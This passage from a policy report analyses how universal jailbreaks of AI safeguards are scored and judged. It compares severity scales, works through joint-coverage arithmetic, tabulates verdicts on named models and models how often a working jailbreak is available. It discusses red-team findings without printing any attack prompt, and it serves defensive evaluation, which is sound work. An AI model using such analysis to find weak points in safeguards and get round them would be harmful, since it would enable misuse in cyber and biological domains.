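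Anthropic's rules don't let anyone lower a level after adding up the scores. But a developer that wants a low rating can score the capability gain as 0, which ends the process before the floor applies. Whether the gain scores 0 or 1 may depend on which models the developer chose for the comparison and how hard the test was.

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. On Anthropic's own draft scale, this finding would give a capability gain of 0 and a rating of CJS-0. The company published the draft within days of the government's decision to lift the controls, so the scale makes a general rule out of the argument Anthropic had just used to defend itself. This doesn't make the rule wrong, and Anthropic drafted the scale with other companies, including Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak. But a government would have good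 reason to want its own assessment, particularly if the scale is meant to help developers and officials discuss risks in consistent terms.

The same worry arises when companies judge entries to their own bounties, but a scale makes it easier to address. A developer could publish the score on each axis, the date, and the models and tools it used as the baseline, without revealing the prompt. Another laboratory or a government institute could then repeat the comparison, which it could not do if the developer said only that the jailbreak was "narrow".

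Neither scale measures what happens after a jailbreak in a particular product. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. The same jailbreak may do much more harm in an agent that can read a company's files than in a chatbot with no tools.

### Cyber jailbreaks only

Neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's framework covers chemical or biological weapons, although Anthropic developed its case for counting universal jailbreaks with those weapons in mind. 0DIN's formula covers chemical and biological subjects, but because it doesn't measure uplift, it can't distinguish a textbook fact from a missing step in making a weapon.

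Even within computer crime, a scale for cyber jailbreaks has gaps. Anthropic lists fraud, scams and cryptocurrency theft as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. It handles some of these with separate classifiers and doesn't consider others harmful. The Chinese studio that used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles therefore wouldn't fit naturally on such a scale, even if it had needed a jailbreak.

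Extending the scales to biology would take more than new examples. In Anthropic's draft, ease of weaponization rates the effort of turning a jailbreak into a working attack, mainly by the skill with language models it takes. In biology, most of that effort is laboratory work, so a jailbreak that a novice could easily use might still be far from a weapon. Capability gain would also be harder to score. Testers can give eight models the same flawed program and check in an afternoon which ones find the flaw, but they can't safely or quickly check which ones give a working procedure for growing a pathogen.

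The non-disclosure agreements criticised in the AI Frontiers essay would also leave outsiders little chance to test a biological rating.

Breadth would also need to be defined differently, as the share of the blocked steps in a single project that a technique unblocks. The Forum gives full marks to a technique that works on two unrelated kinds of attack, but someone trying to make one biological weapon gains nothing from help with an unrelated attack. A technique that unblocked nine of ten steps in one project would deserve a higher score than one that unblocked a single step in each of ten projects, although both would get nine or ten answers out of the model.

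## How the criterion changes the verdict

A severity scale rates one jailbreak at a time. To reach a verdict on a whole system, an evaluator has to combine the results of many attempts, and the method used can decide the verdict.

Suppose a tester tries three techniques on a query set of ten harmful requests and gets these results.

| Technique | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
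| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 8 |
| B | | | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| C | | | | | | | | | | ✓ | 1 |

Eleven of the 30 attempts worked, a success rate of 37%. The system fails if one successful attempt is enough to count as a safeguard failure. It also fails if a technique must work on more than three quarters of the requests, because technique A works on eight of the ten. It passes if a technique must work on all ten.

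Joint coverage is the share of requests that the system answers under at least one of the techniques found so far. Here it is 100%, since each request has at least one tick. The system passes the strictest test for universal jailbreaks, yet someone who knows all three techniques can get every answer.

The same 11 successes could produce a different verdict if they were distributed differently. If A worked on requests 1 to 4, B on 4 to 7 and C on 8 to 10, the average would still be 37% and the joint coverage 100%, but the system would now pass the three-quarters rule. An attacker who wants all ten answers needs all three techniques in either case. An attacker who can manage with eight needs only A in the original grid but all three techniques in the new one. The three-quarters rule therefore captures a real difference between the two grids, but only for attackers who can do without some of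 the answers.

The average is the easiest figure to distort. If the tester adds ten techniques that never work, the average falls from 37% to about 8%, although the original techniques work as well as before.

Joint coverage also shows how much each repair helps. Blocking A would reduce joint coverage to three requests, while blocking C instead would reduce it only to nine.

### Why testers leave out joint coverage

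Anthropic has come closest to reporting joint coverage for a guarded commercial model. In its 2025 contest, it combined each participant's reports but gave no figure for all participants together, which would have been ten out of ten at half detail. Anthropic's January 2026 paper, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and FAR.AI's announcement of its leaderboard give no joint figure either. Zou and colleagues reported pooled shares, but they were studying attacks, not judging whether a product was safe.

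One likely reason is that joint coverage grows with the number of reports. In Anthropic's contest, about 3.5% of the 113 reports answered the hardest question. At that rate, 20 reports would have a 51% chance of including an answer to it, and 113 reports would have a 98% chance. A developer would therefore look worse for inviting more testers.

Some tests also discard data needed to measure joint coverage. FAR.AI dropped any combination of techniques that failed on more than half of its first eight requests. On the grid, this rule would have kept A and dropped B and C, reducing the measured joint coverage from ten to eight.

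Testers could make the figure comparable by fixing the effort, for example by reporting how many requests they had covered together after 100 hours. The effort curve in Clymer and colleagues' safety case already does this for each red-teamer.

### Verdicts on real systems

The table applies the three rules to published results. "Unclear" means that the published numbers don't settle the matter.

| System and test | Any success | One technique, over three quarters of requests | One technique, every request |
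|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, automated test | fails | unclear | passes |
| Anthropic's 2025 prototype, first contest | fails | unclear | passes |
| Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, bounty | fails | fails | fails |
| Anthropic's final 2026 version, bounty | fails | unclear | passes |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI | fails | fails | unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI | unclear | passes | passes |
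| GPT-5.5 before repairs, UK AISI | fails | fails | fails |

In the automated test, 4.4% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded, so the system fails if any successful jailbreak counts as a failure. But Anthropic found that no single way of disguising a prompt got answers to all ten questions, which it took as evidence that the classifiers protect against universal jailbreaks too. That evidence is weak, because the prompts used a fixed set of disguises and couldn't adapt. The automated test also had a looser standard for a successful answer than the contest did, requiring only a quarter of the expected topics, provided at least two were harmful.

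For Anthropic's final version, the verdict depends on a single question. The best technique got answers to more than five of the eight questions but not all of them, so it got six or seven. Seven would meet both criteria. Six is exactly three quarters, which would meet the 75% threshold in FAR.AI's technical report but not the "more than three quarters" that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* requires.

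The weak systems (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's older classifiers and the unrepaired GPT-5.5) fail under every criterion for which there is an answer. The verdict changes with the criterion for systems that stop most but not all attacks. These include the models with the most dangerous abilities, so the choice of criterion matters most where a wrong verdict would do the most harm.

The verdict can depend as much on the tester or the requests as on the criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's test, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* measures refusals instead. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe ones. OpenAI reports that its own monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples in an evaluation it designed to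 be challenging. The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards after SecureBio's test. Still, a buyer who wanted a model that refuses 90% of dangerous biology questions would get opposite answers from the two documents.

OpenAI also uses the word "universal" for a jailbreak that most of the other definitions would exclude. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it tested the best jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the safeguards off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, about one in eight of the tasks it could otherwise do. OpenAI's definition requires a technique to work on many different forbidden requests without redesign, but sets no minimum share. FAR.AI would not have counted this jailbreak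 as universal. OpenAI sensibly treated it as a serious weakness, since a tenth of a large set of cyber attacks is still many attacks, and changed the safeguards until the jailbroken model solved none of the tasks.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak

Some developers no longer expect to prevent all universal jailbreaks. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI wrote that some will probably exist for any model, and that it tries to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" to find one. The main measure in Anthropic's January 2026 paper also reflects how hard jailbreaks are to find. Anthropic counted serious jailbreaks per thousand prompts sent by red-teamers, which works out to one in about 53,000 prompts for the older classifiers and one in 198,000 for the final version. FAR.AI reports a dollar cost for finding a jailbreak.

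The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a better measure than whether one exists, but it can also be ambiguous. Anthropic says its final version had the longest minimum time to find a serious jailbreak, at 30 hours. But testers found only one, so 30 hours is also the average, and the average was 33 hours for the two-stage version and higher still for the single classifier before it. The final version is therefore the strongest of the three by minimum time and the weakest by average time. The minimum is the better guide to danger, but one jailbreak is too few to support either ranking.

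OpenAI still worries more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work on one task. It reasons that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each turn gets worse results at a cost that "increases exponentially".

Whether an attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of turns depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose each turn has a 50% chance of getting through. If one failure ends the whole attack, an attacker has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing 20 turns. If the attacker can retry the same turn, 20 turns take 40 attempts on average, and the effort grows only in proportion to the number of turns. Account bans and lost progress put real attacks somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI's claim therefore depends on how quickly it bans people, and the system card doesn't give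 the number of blocked attempts an account can make.

### What developers did after a universal jailbreak

UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 did not stop the launch. OpenAI changed the safeguards and released the model on 23 April 2026 without an outside retest of the final version, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for longer. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, and OpenAI changed the system in response to each round of UK AISI's attacks. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026) reports that a small number of companies got the model first, on 26 June, as part of OpenAI's dealings with the US government. OpenAI released it generally on 9 July, even though UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had reported.

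The rounds of testing suggest that the repairs were narrow. If blocking one jailbreak had made the next much harder to find, UK AISI should have slowed down or found none in a later round. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The system card doesn't give the time for each round, so later searches may have taken longer than earlier ones. Unlike real attackers, UK AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and see which messages the classifiers had flagged.

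Anthropic responded to the four techniques that beat its older classifiers by redesigning the system and running new bounties. The single classifier that replaced the pair had less than half as many serious jailbreaks per prompt but cost 50% more to run, and the later versions were mainly attempts to reduce that cost. Anthropic didn't say what it changed after experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version.

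How broadly a jailbreak works hasn't determined how strongly people respond to it. Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak got only an automatic reply from xAI, while one that Anthropic called narrow led to Fable 5's removal from the market.

None of these developers has said publicly that it cancelled or withdrew a model because of a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions a leading laboratory that delayed a launch to add stronger biological and cyber safeguards, without naming the company or saying whether a jailbreak was the reason. In practice, one universal jailbreak found before release has meant more work for the developer and perhaps a delay. OpenAI's working standard is how much it costs to find a jailbreak and how quickly the company can block it. Anthropic uses similar measures in its research, though its public summary of the January 2026 results still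 emphasises that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak.

### How often a jailbreak is available

Neither company has published a threshold for cost or speed, so outsiders can't tell what would count as failing. A simple model shows how the two combine. Suppose attackers need F days to find a universal jailbreak, the developer needs D days to notice and block it, and the attackers then start again. The share of the time during which a working jailbreak exists is

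exposure = D / (F + D)

If a jailbreak takes 30 days to find and three days to block, the safeguard is exposed 9% of the time. If finding one takes six hours, as it did for GPT-5.5, the safeguard is exposed 92% of the time.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each repair takes three days, attackers must take at least 12 days to find each new jailbreak to keep within one day in five, and at least 27 days for one in ten. A developer could stay within the same limits when jailbreaks are easier to find by repairing them faster. But if attackers needed only six hours to find each one, the developer would have to repair it within about 90 minutes for one day in five, or 40 minutes for one in ten.

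The model is too favorable to the developer in one respect, because D starts when the attackers find the jailbreak, not when the developer hears about it. An attacker who doesn't share a jailbreak and uses it sparingly could keep it working for months. The model is too unfavorable to the developer in another respect, since most attackers are much slower than UK AISI's experts and can lose their accounts while they search.

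### What each rule rewards

If any successful jailbreak counts as a safeguard failure, the easiest way for a developer to pass is to search less thoroughly for jailbreaks. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, because the record might later help someone prove negligence. This criterion also encourages developers to block many harmless requests and testers to collect the easiest jailbreaks.

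An "all ten" rule lets a developer pass by fully protecting one request. If Anthropic had done this for the hardest question in its first contest, no technique could have counted as universal, even one that worked on the other nine. Anthropic's later bounties show that testers who are paid mainly for universal jailbreaks also have little reason to submit techniques like B and C.

Any rule that applies to a single domain rewards work on that domain. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* says testers took hours to unlock biological misuse but only minutes to unlock other harmful requests because companies deliberately invested in defending against a subset of requests. The speaker adds that a model can look robust in its system card while users soon post its toxic answers online. Companies are right to prioritize biology, but passing a biology test provides very little evidence about the other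 domains.

A rule that judges safeguards by the cost of breaking them gives developers a reason to fund more testing, because a long search that finds nothing raises the lower bound on that cost. But hours spent by weak testers raise it just as much, unless the rule also sets a minimum skill level. FAR.AI avoids this problem by running the same attacks on every model, although a developer could then train its safeguards against those attacks.

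A rule based on repair speed would encourage developers to welcome reports, since quick fixes would help their record. It would also reward them for blocking only the exact prompt reported and not its variations. Asking whoever found the jailbreak to attack the repaired system would discourage this. OpenAI had UK AISI retest its repairs this way during the GPT-5.6 rounds, but not for the final version of GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside body to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long each took to fix. If that body also kept the narrow reports, it could calculate joint coverage without asking the developer.
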